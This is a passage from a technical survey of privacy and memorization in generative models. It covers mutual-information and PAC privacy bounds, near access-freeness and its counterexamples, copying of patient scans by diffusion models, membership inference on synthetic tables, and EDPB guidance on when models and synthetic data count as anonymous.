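and the average share of a record is at most the total divided by N. For the largest ImageNet network and 100,000 images, the fitted total is about 257 nats, which gives an average of at most 0.0026 nats per image.

This does limit a weak kind of membership inference, in which the attacker sees one sample and knows the population but none of the other training records. By the same square-root bound, this attacker's TPR exceeds the FPR by at most √(0.0026/2), or 3.6 percentage points, on average over records.

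The sum rule fails when records depend on each other. If two records contain the same secret coin toss and a sample reveals it, the total is 0.69 nats, but each record's share is also 0.69 nats, so the shares add up to twice the total. Photographs of one person, or copies of one picture on several websites, can cause the same problem.

### Why the average can hide an exposed person

The average share can be close to zero even when one person is completely exposed. Suppose a table lists 100,000 patients whose ages and postcodes are public, while their diagnoses are secret and independent. One patient is the only resident of a remote postcode. A model generates rows for any postcode on request, and it always returns this patient's real diagnosis for theirs. If the diagnosis was equally likely to be positive or negative, one sample for that postcode reveals 0.69 nats about it. If the sample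 reveals nothing about anyone else, the average share is 0.000007 nats.

The same thing happens when all the records come from one population. The information about a record is then an average over everything the record might have been. If one record in 100,000 is of a rare kind, and a sample reveals 10 nats about such a record, the rare kind adds only 0.0001 nats to the average.

An attacker who knows the other records can also learn much more than the shares suggest. Suppose each record is a fair coin toss and the sample shows only whether the number of heads is odd or even. An attacker who knows none of the other tosses learns nothing about a given toss from the sample, but one who knows all the others can work it out with certainty.

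The total information can also grow with every sample. Samples are independent once the model is fixed, so m samples carry at most m times the information of one. If one sample carries 0.02 nats, 100 samples may carry 2 nats, which raises the square-root bound from 0.10 to 1, where it no longer rules anything out. The limit on how often any single output is a copy stays the same, but an attacker can combine the outputs to learn about the training set.

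Differential privacy avoids these problems because it covers the worst case. When δ = 0, it limits the information about any one record to ε nats, however many samples a privately trained model generates. But low mutual information does not imply differential privacy, as the example of the patient in the remote postcode shows.

### PAC privacy

*PAC Privacy* (Xiao and Devadas, 2022) bases a privacy guarantee directly on mutual information. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". The data owner draws a dataset X from a known distribution and releases an output M(X). The guarantee limits the probability that an attacker who knows the distribution and the procedure can reconstruct X, or some part of it, well enough to meet a chosen criterion.

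Let p₀ be the best chance of success without the output and p the chance with it. The central theorem is

p · ln(p/p₀) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − p₀)) ≤ I(X; M(X))

If p₀ is 1% and the mutual information is 0.02 nats, p is at most about 3.6%. For rare events, this inequality is much stronger than the square-root bound. It also applies to copying. With a baseline of one in a billion, 0.02 nats would allow a copying rate of only about 0.15%, compared with 10% under the square-root bound.

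The method's main advantage is that it needs no worst-case analysis of the procedure. The owner runs the procedure on many datasets drawn from the distribution, measures how much the output varies, and adds enough noise to keep the mutual information below a target. However, the guarantee depends on the assumed distribution and averages over datasets drawn from it. According to *PAC Privacy*, this kind of guarantee and a worst-case one are not comparable in general.

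*PAC Privacy Preserving Diffusion Models* (2023) applied PAC privacy to diffusion models. Its method perturbs the data with Gaussian noise matched to the covariance of the images, according to *Protecting Sensitive Data in Image Synthesis via PAC-Private Adaptation for Diffusion Models* (2026), which extends PAC privacy to the adaptation of diffusion models.

### Near access-freeness

Near access-freeness compares a model with one that had no access to a particular work. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023) proposed it in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* for copyright, where a plaintiff must show that the defendant had access to the plaintiff's work and that the defendant's work is substantially similar to it.

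For each copyrighted work C, let safe_C be a model trained without C. A model p is k-near access-free if, for every work C, prompt x and output y,

p(y | x) ≤ 2^k · safe_C(y | x)

k is measured in bits, so a k of 1 means no output is more than twice as likely as it would be under the safe model. The same limit applies to any set of outputs. If the safe model produces something substantially similar to C with probability one in a billion, a model with a k of 10 does so with probability at most about one in a million.

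The inequality resembles differential privacy but restricts only the outputs. Vyas and colleagues point out that a near access-free model could store its entire training set in its weights, as long as it never generated anything too similar to the protected works. The inequality holds in only one direction and needs no added noise. Leaking a few bits can be harmless for copyright but still a serious breach of privacy, since one bit may be enough to reveal a diagnosis.

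Training a separate safe model for every work would be far too expensive, so Vyas and colleagues use only two. They split the training data into halves, making sure that each copyrighted work appears in only one of them, and train a model on each. Call the models q₁ and q₂. For any work, at least one of them is safe. The final model is

p(y) = min(q₁(y), q₂(y)) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Since p(y) is at most q₁(y)/Z and at most q₂(y)/Z, the model is near access-free with k = log₂(1/Z). Z equals one minus the total variation distance between q₁ and q₂, so k is small when the two models mostly agree.

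For example, suppose that q₁ outputs a copy of a work C₁ half the time, and q₂ outputs a copy of another work C₂ half the time. Otherwise, both draw from the same distribution of new images, which contains neither work. The minimum of the two probabilities is zero for each copy, and for any other image it is half the image's probability under the shared distribution. Z is therefore one half, k is 1 bit, and the final model never produces either copy.

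The construction fails if the same work appears in both halves. If a work can appear in up to m records, the developer must split the data into m + 1 parts and train one model on each. For heavily duplicated images, like most of those extracted from Stable Diffusion, the developer would have to either find the duplicates and keep them in the same part or train more than 100 models.

### The diffusion experiment

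A diffusion model does not readily give the probability of a finished image, so Vyas and colleagues tested a variant that rejects some of the images it generates. It generates images with a model trained on all the data and keeps an image only if log₂(p/q) is at most k for each of the two half-data models, where p is the probability under the full model and q is the probability under the half-data model. Both probabilities are computed for the whole sequence of denoising steps. The guarantee for the kept images is k + log₂(1/a), where a is the share kept.

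The training data was CIFAR-10 plus many copies of two other images, which made up about 2% of the data and stood in for copyrighted works. The data was split into two halves, with one of these images in each. The model trained on all the data reproduced both images, and each model trained on one half reproduced the image in its half.

With a threshold of 500 bits, the filter rejected 3.5% of the images. Vyas and colleagues found no copies in 2,000 filtered samples, by eye or by measuring distances. The copies had a much higher log₂(p/q) than the other images, so one threshold separated the two groups cleanly.

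A k of 500 allows the probability of an output to rise by a factor of 2⁵⁰⁰. Vyas and colleagues estimate that a safe model would generate any given CIFAR-10 image with a probability of only about 2⁻⁷⁶⁸⁰, so an exact copy would be practically impossible even after this increase. The estimate does not cover near-copies, whose total probability could be far higher because about 2⁷¹³³ images differ from a given CIFAR-10 image by at most two brightness levels in every pixel value.

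The test was also easy, because the two images were repeated so often that the models memorized them strongly, and the researchers knew where the copies were. The experiment did not show whether the filter would catch rare copies in a large dataset.

### Objections to near access-freeness

*Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?* (Elkin-Koren, Hacohen et al., 2023) argues that neither near access-freeness nor differential privacy matches copyright law. Both are too strict, because copyright permits the use of ideas, facts and public-domain works, and sometimes of protected expression, as under fair use. They are also too lenient, because protected expression can appear in many training records through copies, quotations and derivative works. Removing one record then leaves the expression in the supposedly safe model.

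Cohen (2025), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, accepts these points but denies that anyone wants to replace copyright law with a formula. The aim is a condition that is sufficient to prevent infringement, so it can be stricter than necessary but not too lenient.

Cohen also proves that near access-freeness is too lenient in a more basic way. In one counterexample, the training algorithm stores a table that links a short description of each work to the work itself. A user enters the description of a work C, and this description contains none of C's protected expression. The model trained on C looks up the description and returns C with certainty. The other model has no entry for the description, so it behaves normally and gives C a probability of, say, one in a billion. The minimum of the two distributions is zero everywhere except at C, so after rescaling, the final model outputs C with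 certainty.

This does not contradict the theorem of Vyas and colleagues. Z is one in a billion for this prompt, so k is about 30 bits, and multiplying one in a billion by 2³⁰ gives a limit of about 1. The guarantee holds for this prompt but provides no protection, because a probability can never exceed 1 anyway.

Cohen's other counterexample has a small k for every prompt. The safe model answers each prompt with a fair coin toss. The trained model uses a slightly biased coin, and the direction of the bias for prompt j encodes the j-th bit of the training data. With a k of 0.1, the model can give the correct bit 53.6% of the time. A user who repeats the prompt about 5,400 times and takes the majority answer has less than a one-in-a-million chance of getting the bit wrong. The user can recover the entire dataset by doing this for every prompt.

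Both counterexamples show that the definition cannot rule out this behavior, but they use models designed to leak, so they don't show that ordinary diffusion models would behave this way. Cohen also describes an attack by Xiang Li, Shen and Kawaguchi on text-to-image diffusion models with a similar filter. When the prompt was an image's original caption, a single output infringed 0.40% of the time, and repeated attempts raised the attacker's success rate to 13.64%. With optimized prompts, the figures were 8.52% and 77.36%. But their filter kept a fixed percentage of outputs instead of using a fixed threshold, so the theorem does not apply to it directly.

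Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann object on legal grounds that a defendant who copied a work cannot escape liability by showing that they would have copied it from somewhere else anyway. Cohen agrees that comparison with a safe model is no defence once a copy exists, so the method can help only by making copies rare.

Cohen's alternative returns to differential privacy. It protects users who would rarely copy a work by accident if the model had never seen it. Let β be the highest such probability for a user, and N the number of copyrighted works that the training data draw on. If training is differentially private and no work contributes to more than one record, the user's risk of copying any work is at most

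(e^ε · N + 1) · β + N · δ

With an ε of 5, 200,000 works and a negligible δ, keeping this risk below 10% requires a β below about three in a billion. Cohen's example gives one in a million, which does not match the formula. Cohen guesses that a careful user could achieve a β between one in a million and one in a billion, but nobody can check this. Cohen also considers it hopeless to assemble a large enough pretraining dataset in which no work appears twice, so the result is more relevant to fine-tuning on tens of thousands of records.

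### Adversarial fingerprinting

The bounds above cover whole training sets or every possible output. In *Quantifying Sample Anonymity in Score-Based Generative Models with Adversarial Fingerprinting*, Dombrowski and Kainz (2023) instead try to estimate the chance that a model reproduces one identifiable medical image. They imagine an attacker who knows a patient has a distinctive feature, such as a tattoo or implant, and searches generated images for it.

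To simulate this, they add a grey circle to one training image and train a diffusion model on the dataset. They also train two classifiers, one to detect the circle and one to recognize the underlying image. They count a generated picture as a breach if both classifiers give a positive result.

They then measure how strongly the model tends to reproduce the marked image. They add noise to the image up to a level t between 0 and 1, denoise it with the model, and check whether the same image comes back. The indicator t′ is the highest noise level at which it comes back at least once in 16 attempts. A t′ near 1 means that the model can recover the image from almost pure noise, which is where ordinary generation starts.

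The table shows results for 50,000 generated images from each of six models, trained on different collections of small medical images. "Expected" is the average number of copies from a sampler that only copied training images at random.

| Collection | Training images | Copies | Expected | t′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaMNIST | 1,080 | 52 | 46.3 | 0.998 |
| BreastMNIST | 546 | 57 | 91.6 | 0.886 |
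| PneumoniaMNIST | 4,708 | 2 | 10.6 | 0.719 |
| OrganSMNIST | 13,940 | 0 | 3.6 | 0.582 |
| BloodMNIST | 11,959 | 0 | 4.2 | 0.241 |
| ChestMNIST | 78,468 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.206 |

The indicator falls in the same order as the number of copies relative to the expected number, so it does seem to track memorization.

Dombrowski and Kainz do not prove an upper bound, though they present their method as a way to estimate one. They approximate the probability of all identifying images with an integral over noise levels and derive an upper sum for that integral. They find the sum infeasible to compute, so they use t′ instead. They acknowledge that t′ is an indicator of the probability, not an estimate of it.

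Counting copies gives a firmer result. On tissue images from the PathMNIST collection, a model trained on 1,000 images produced 151 copies of the marked image in 150,000 samples, almost exactly the 150 expected from random copying. Models trained on 5,000 to 50,000 images each produced none in 150,000 samples, which implies, with 95% confidence, that each model's chance of producing a copy is below about one in 50,000 per sample. That limit applies only to ordinary sampling, to copies that the classifiers recognize and to the one image that was marked. To get the same assurance for every patient, an owner would have to repeat the search for every record.

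## Synthetic medical and tabular data and the legal test of anonymity

Hospitals and banks often want to share data that the law restricts. They can train a generative model on the real records and publish synthetic ones instead. If the synthetic records are anonymous, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not apply to them. But a hospital may have only a few hundred scans of a given kind, and diffusion models copy training examples most when the training set is small.

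### Copies of patient scans

In *Unconditional Latent Diffusion Models Memorize Patient Imaging Data*, Dar, Seyfarth and colleagues (2024) trained latent diffusion models on four collections of scans, using two common software packages, MedDiff and MONAI. They generated as many synthetic scans from each model as it was trained on.

| Collection | Training scans | Package | Training scans with a copy | Synthetic scans that are copies |
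|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary arteries (CT, 3D) | 242 | MedDiff | 43.8% | 91.7% |
| Coronary arteries (CT, 3D) | 242 | MONAI | 40.5% | 83.1% |
| Knees (MRI, 3D) | 904 | MedDiff | 40.2% | 76.1% |
| Knees (MRI, 3D) | 904 | MONAI | 48.2% | 87.4% |
| Brains (MRI, 3D) | 1,000 | MedDiff | 24.8% | 37.3% |
| Brains (MRI, 3D) | 1,000 | MONAI | 30.8% | 51.0% |
| X-rays (2D) | 10,000 | MONAI | 32.6% | 54.5% |

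To find copies, Dar and colleagues trained a network to convert each scan into a short list of numbers that barely changes when the scan is flipped, slightly rotated or altered in contrast. They correlated each training scan's list with that of its closest synthetic scan. They counted the synthetic scan as a copy if the correlation exceeded a threshold that only 5% of training scans passed when compared with real scans from a separate validation set.

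Two checks support the high rates. A person labelled 100 pairs by eye for each model except the MedDiff brain model, whose images were too poor. The detector found 81% to 100% of the copies and correctly classed 86% to 95% of the other pairs as non-copies. Dar and colleagues also tested it on real scans that were not in the models' training data. It wrongly classed 2.2% of the brain scans and 5.9% of the X-rays as copies, far below the rates in the table.

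Many of the copies are imperfect. Two experts each graded 50 detected X-ray copies and rejected six of them. One expert considered six exact, apart from changes such as rotation or contrast, and the other considered 13 exact. The rest lacked small details, such as fine vessels or foreign objects. The coronary copies were closer, with 16 and 22 of 25 graded as exact.

Dar and colleagues trained models on 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 X-rays, using each image equally often. As the training set grew, the share of patients whose images were copied fell from 54% to 18%, but the number rose from about 2,700 to 3,500. Randomly flipping and rotating the training images reduced the share for 10,000 X-rays from 32.6% to 5.6%, which is about the detector's false-alarm rate. For coronary scans, the share fell only from 40.5% to 36.0%.

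Dar and colleagues conclude that diffusion models are more prone to memorization than other generators, but their results are mixed. On X-rays, radiologists rated a GAN's images almost as highly as those from diffusion models, and the only copies flagged among the GAN's images were a few false detections. On all three collections of 3D scans, however, a transformer-based generator copied more of the training scans than either diffusion model.

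### Detectors that miss copies

A detector that works on one type of scan may fail on another. *Auditing Patient Privacy in Medical Generative Models* (Scardace, Guarnera and colleagues, 2026) compared detectors on two-dimensional slices of brain MRI. The researchers deliberately made their diffusion model memorize by duplicating training images, training for longer and giving each image a unique caption. This produced many copies for testing, but the experiment does not measure how often copying happens in normal use. Three experts sorted 8,780 pairs of real and synthetic slices into exact duplicates, near-duplicates and unrelated images, with almost perfect agreement.

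When Scardace and colleagues retrained Dar and colleagues' detector on these data, it found fewer than 2% of the exact duplicates. Their own detector, DeepSSIM++, learns to predict a standard measure of structural similarity between aligned images, but does not need alignment itself. On pairs with random flips, small rotations and changes in contrast, it correctly labelled 58% of exact duplicates and 85% of near-duplicates, while the standard measure found no exact duplicates. DeepSSIM++ can compare about 200 million pairs in five seconds, though its thresholds may need adjusting for other types of scan.

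This result means that if a hospital runs an existing detector on a new type of scan and finds nothing, it has little evidence of safety. The result does not overturn Dar and colleagues' figures, which they checked by hand on their own data.

*Generating multi-pathological and multi-modal images and labels for brain MRI* reports that synthetic tumours resembled training examples more than synthetic healthy anatomy did, and suggests that tumours are easier to memorize because of their distinctive shapes and positions. A similarity score for the whole brain could miss a copied tumour, so unusual features need a separate check. The paper also describes the criteria for judging memorization as "subjective and non-standardised".

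### Private training with scarce images

DP-SGD is harder to use on small datasets. In *No Free Lunch for Synthetic Images under Data Scarcity Conditions*, Arroyo Galende, Almodóvar and colleagues (2026) compared a diffusion model, a GAN and a variational autoencoder on handwritten digits and two sets of medical images. As they increased the noise, images from the diffusion model and the GAN kept more of their quality and usefulness for training classifiers than images from the autoencoder did.

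To estimate leakage, they trained one model with a chosen rare record and another without it, then compared how likely each was to generate that record:

estimated leakage = ln(probability density with the record / probability density without it)

Arroyo Galende and colleagues call this quantity ε, but it does not provide the guarantee of differential privacy, which covers every record and every possible output. The densities are also hard to estimate from few images, so they compress the images and infer density from the distances between neighbours. By their description, the second model also has no access to the record's class, so the estimate also includes the influence of any other records in that class.

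A data owner whose users only need a classifier could train one on the synthetic images and release that instead. *Can Synthetic Images Replace Real Data?* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that this often gave a better balance of privacy and usefulness for varied photographs of faces and skin conditions. For chest X-rays, releasing the synthetic images was less risky than releasing the classifier with some methods.

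### Leakage from synthetic tables

Diffusion models for tabular data also leak information about their training data. In *On Privacy in Data-Space Tabular Diffusion Models*, Zamanlooy, Bassak and colleagues (2026) attacked two leading models, ClavaDDPM and TabDiff. By default, the models were trained on either 20,000 transactions from a Czech bank or 10,000 records of diabetes patients from US hospitals.

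The main attack by Zamanlooy and colleagues computes the denoising loss of a candidate row at several noise levels and with hundreds of noise vectors. A classifier trained on shadow models uses these losses to predict whether the row was a member. An attacker who has only synthetic rows can train a new diffusion model on them and compute the losses from that model. Zamanlooy and colleagues measured the share of members found at a 10% false-positive rate, at which random guessing would find 10% of members. Work on images commonly uses a much stricter rate of 1%.

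They compared the attacks with distance to closest record, a common privacy score for synthetic tables. They computed it as the share of synthetic rows that lie closer to a training row than to any held-out row. If the training and held-out sets are equally large, the ideal score is 50%, because a generator that favours no training row should produce rows closer to each set equally often.

| Change | Success of the main attack | Distance score |
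|---|---|---|
| More training steps | Rises almost steadily | Rises for ClavaDDPM but understates the leakage; stays near ideal for TabDiff |
| More training rows | Falls sharply | Improves for ClavaDDPM; stays near ideal for TabDiff |
| Larger networks | Generally rises | Follows the attack only for ClavaDDPM on the diabetes data |
| More synthetic rows released | Rises | Misses the increase |
| More denoising steps | Usually rises | Misleading for both models |

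When Zamanlooy and colleagues trained one shadow model instead of 20 for the bank data, or instead of seven for the diabetes data, the share of members their attack found with full access to ClavaDDPM fell by less than three percentage points. The attack still worked when the attacker's bank data came from other accounts or a later period. It became noticeably weaker when the shadow models trained for far fewer steps than the target, and it failed on the diabetes data when the shadow models were too small.

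These tests cover individual rows, but a bank customer may have hundreds of transactions in the table. An attacker who combines the evidence from all of them could learn more about the customer than a test of one row suggests. The study also leaves out tabular models that work in a compressed space because nobody has developed a strong attack on them, though they may still be vulnerable.

### Why distance scores fail

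The distance score is an average over synthetic rows, so one exposed person hardly affects it. Suppose a hospital trains a model on 10,000 rows and holds out another 10,000. One in every 10,000 outputs copies a particular patient's row, and the rest are equally likely to be closer to either set. The score rises from 50% to only 50.005%, yet a release of 10,000 synthetic rows has a 63% chance of containing that patient's row.

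The score also doesn't reflect how much data the owner releases. Zamanlooy and colleagues explain that generating more rows doesn't change the distribution the model draws them from, so the score stays about the same even though each row gives an attacker more evidence. And because the score is computed only from outputs, it cannot detect leakage through the weights.

Distances can still be useful as part of an attack. On the diabetes data, a classifier that used only distance-based features could infer membership. Combining several distances for each candidate row reveals information that is lost in a single average over the whole dataset. Zamanlooy and colleagues found three similar scores just as unreliable. One often indicated high risk when the attack with full access to the model found none.

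### When a model counts as anonymous

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) issues guidance on how to apply the GDPR. In its Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB (2024) states that AI models trained on personal data are not always anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if two likelihoods are insignificant:

- the likelihood that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training set directly from the model
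- the likelihood that someone could obtain such data through queries, whether intentionally or not

An assessment of anonymity has to consider all the means that somebody is reasonably likely to use to identify a person. The law firm William Fry reads this as including membership inference. According to the IAPP's *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models*, the organization responsible for the data has to demonstrate anonymity with evidence.

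The standard applies to each person separately. Clyde & Co's *Artificial Intelligence and Data Protection* (2025) gives the example of a model that could be non-anonymous as a whole because one public figure's data are easier to extract than everyone else's. On this reading, Stable Diffusion 1.4 would probably fail the standard because it reproduces the portrait of Ann Graham Lotz.

### The 2026 draft guidelines

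Since that opinion, the EU Court of Justice has ruled in *EDPS v SRB* (2025) that the same data can be personal for one organization and anonymous for another. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) build on this ruling. The public consultation runs until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). Once final, the guidelines will replace guidance from 2014, according to Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026).

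The draft sets out three criteria, and data that meet all of them count as anonymous:

1. **No record isolation.** The data contain no unique combination of values that relates to a single person. A synthetic row may be unique without relating to anyone, but a copy of a patient's row does relate to that patient.
2. **No linkage.** Nobody can match records in the data with other information about the same person.
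3. **No inference.** Nobody can use the data to learn something about a particular person that could affect that person's rights or interests and that general knowledge would not reveal.

The EDPB explicitly applies the third criterion to AI models and synthetic data. It also treats membership inference as a possible violation, because membership alone can be revealing. Data that fail a criterion are not automatically personal, but the owner must then examine whether someone could use the failure to single out a person.

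Whether a copied scan identifies a patient can depend on who receives it. A researcher may be unable to identify the patient from an unnamed coronary scan without other scans of the same person, but a hospital that holds such scans could match the copy to a name. Scardace and colleagues cite earlier work that re-identified people from brain MRI with 100% accuracy. If the owner publishes the scans, it must assume that anyone can obtain them, including people with other scans of the same patients.

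The EDPB also advises owners against relying on a recipient's lack of motivation, and it does not count a contract that forbids re-identification as a legal prohibition. It notes that most known techniques need few resources, and the successful attack with a single shadow model supports this. The EDPB expects AI agents to reduce the resources needed even further.

### The test with and without a person's data

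When an owner can't trace how an inference arises, the draft suggests generating the synthetic data twice, once from the full dataset and once without the person's data. The inference relies on that person's data if it works only with the first version, and comes from knowledge about the population if it works equally well with both. For example, a synthetic dataset might show that a combination of age and symptoms usually indicates diabetes. Inferring that a patient probably has diabetes does not violate the criterion if the same pattern appears without that patient's record.

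This comparison closely resembles the one in per-instance differential privacy, since it concerns one actual dataset and one person. But the draft's comparison removes everything about the person, whereas a privacy guarantee for single scans is weaker for a patient with several.

Randomness in training makes the test harder to carry out than the draft suggests. Two training runs on the same data produce different models, so a difference between one model trained with a patient's record and one trained without it may have nothing to do with the patient. A reliable comparison needs many runs of each kind, as in the likelihood ratio attack with shadow models. An owner could do this for a few people and a small tabular model, but it would hardly be practical for every patient and a large image model.

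### What attacks and formal bounds can show

An attack that works on only one person can show that data are not anonymous, but only if the attacker knows when to trust the result. The EDPB gives the example of an inference that correctly identifies the salary of one employee in a large organization. If the attacker cannot tell which employee it is, the inference does not violate the criterion. This is a reason to measure attacks at a low false-positive rate.

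Differential privacy fits the requirement to protect every person better than any average does. If δ is negligible, it limits how far an attacker's belief can move:

odds of membership after seeing the output ≤ e^ε · odds before

With ε at 1, an attacker who initially sees a 1% chance that a patient was in the dataset can raise that estimate to at most about 2.7%, and one who starts at 50% can reach at most 73%. With ε at 10, the limit for an attacker who starts at 1% is 99.6%. The draft's test is whether a person's belief would change enough to affect a decision, but it gives no numerical threshold for that change or for "insignificant", so an owner cannot use it to determine a legally safe ε.

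Weaker bounds are harder to use as legal evidence. A limit on mutual information can hold even when one patient is exposed, and the guarantee for samples from an ordinary model would also hold if a few real records were published. Per-record estimates of exposure can help a data owner find the patients most at risk, but the practical versions don't provide a guarantee.

Both the opinion and the draft call for a case-by-case assessment, and neither prescribes a particular attack or false-positive rate. Two hospitals could therefore test the same synthetic scans with different copy detectors and reach opposite conclusions. It is also unclear how a regulator would treat a copy that lacks a few small vessels but still matches the patient's other scans.

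Anonymized data can become personal again if a new attack makes identification likely enough, so the EDPB recommends reassessing them periodically. If that happened, a hospital could shut down a model it hosts, but it could not recall synthetic scans that others had already downloaded.
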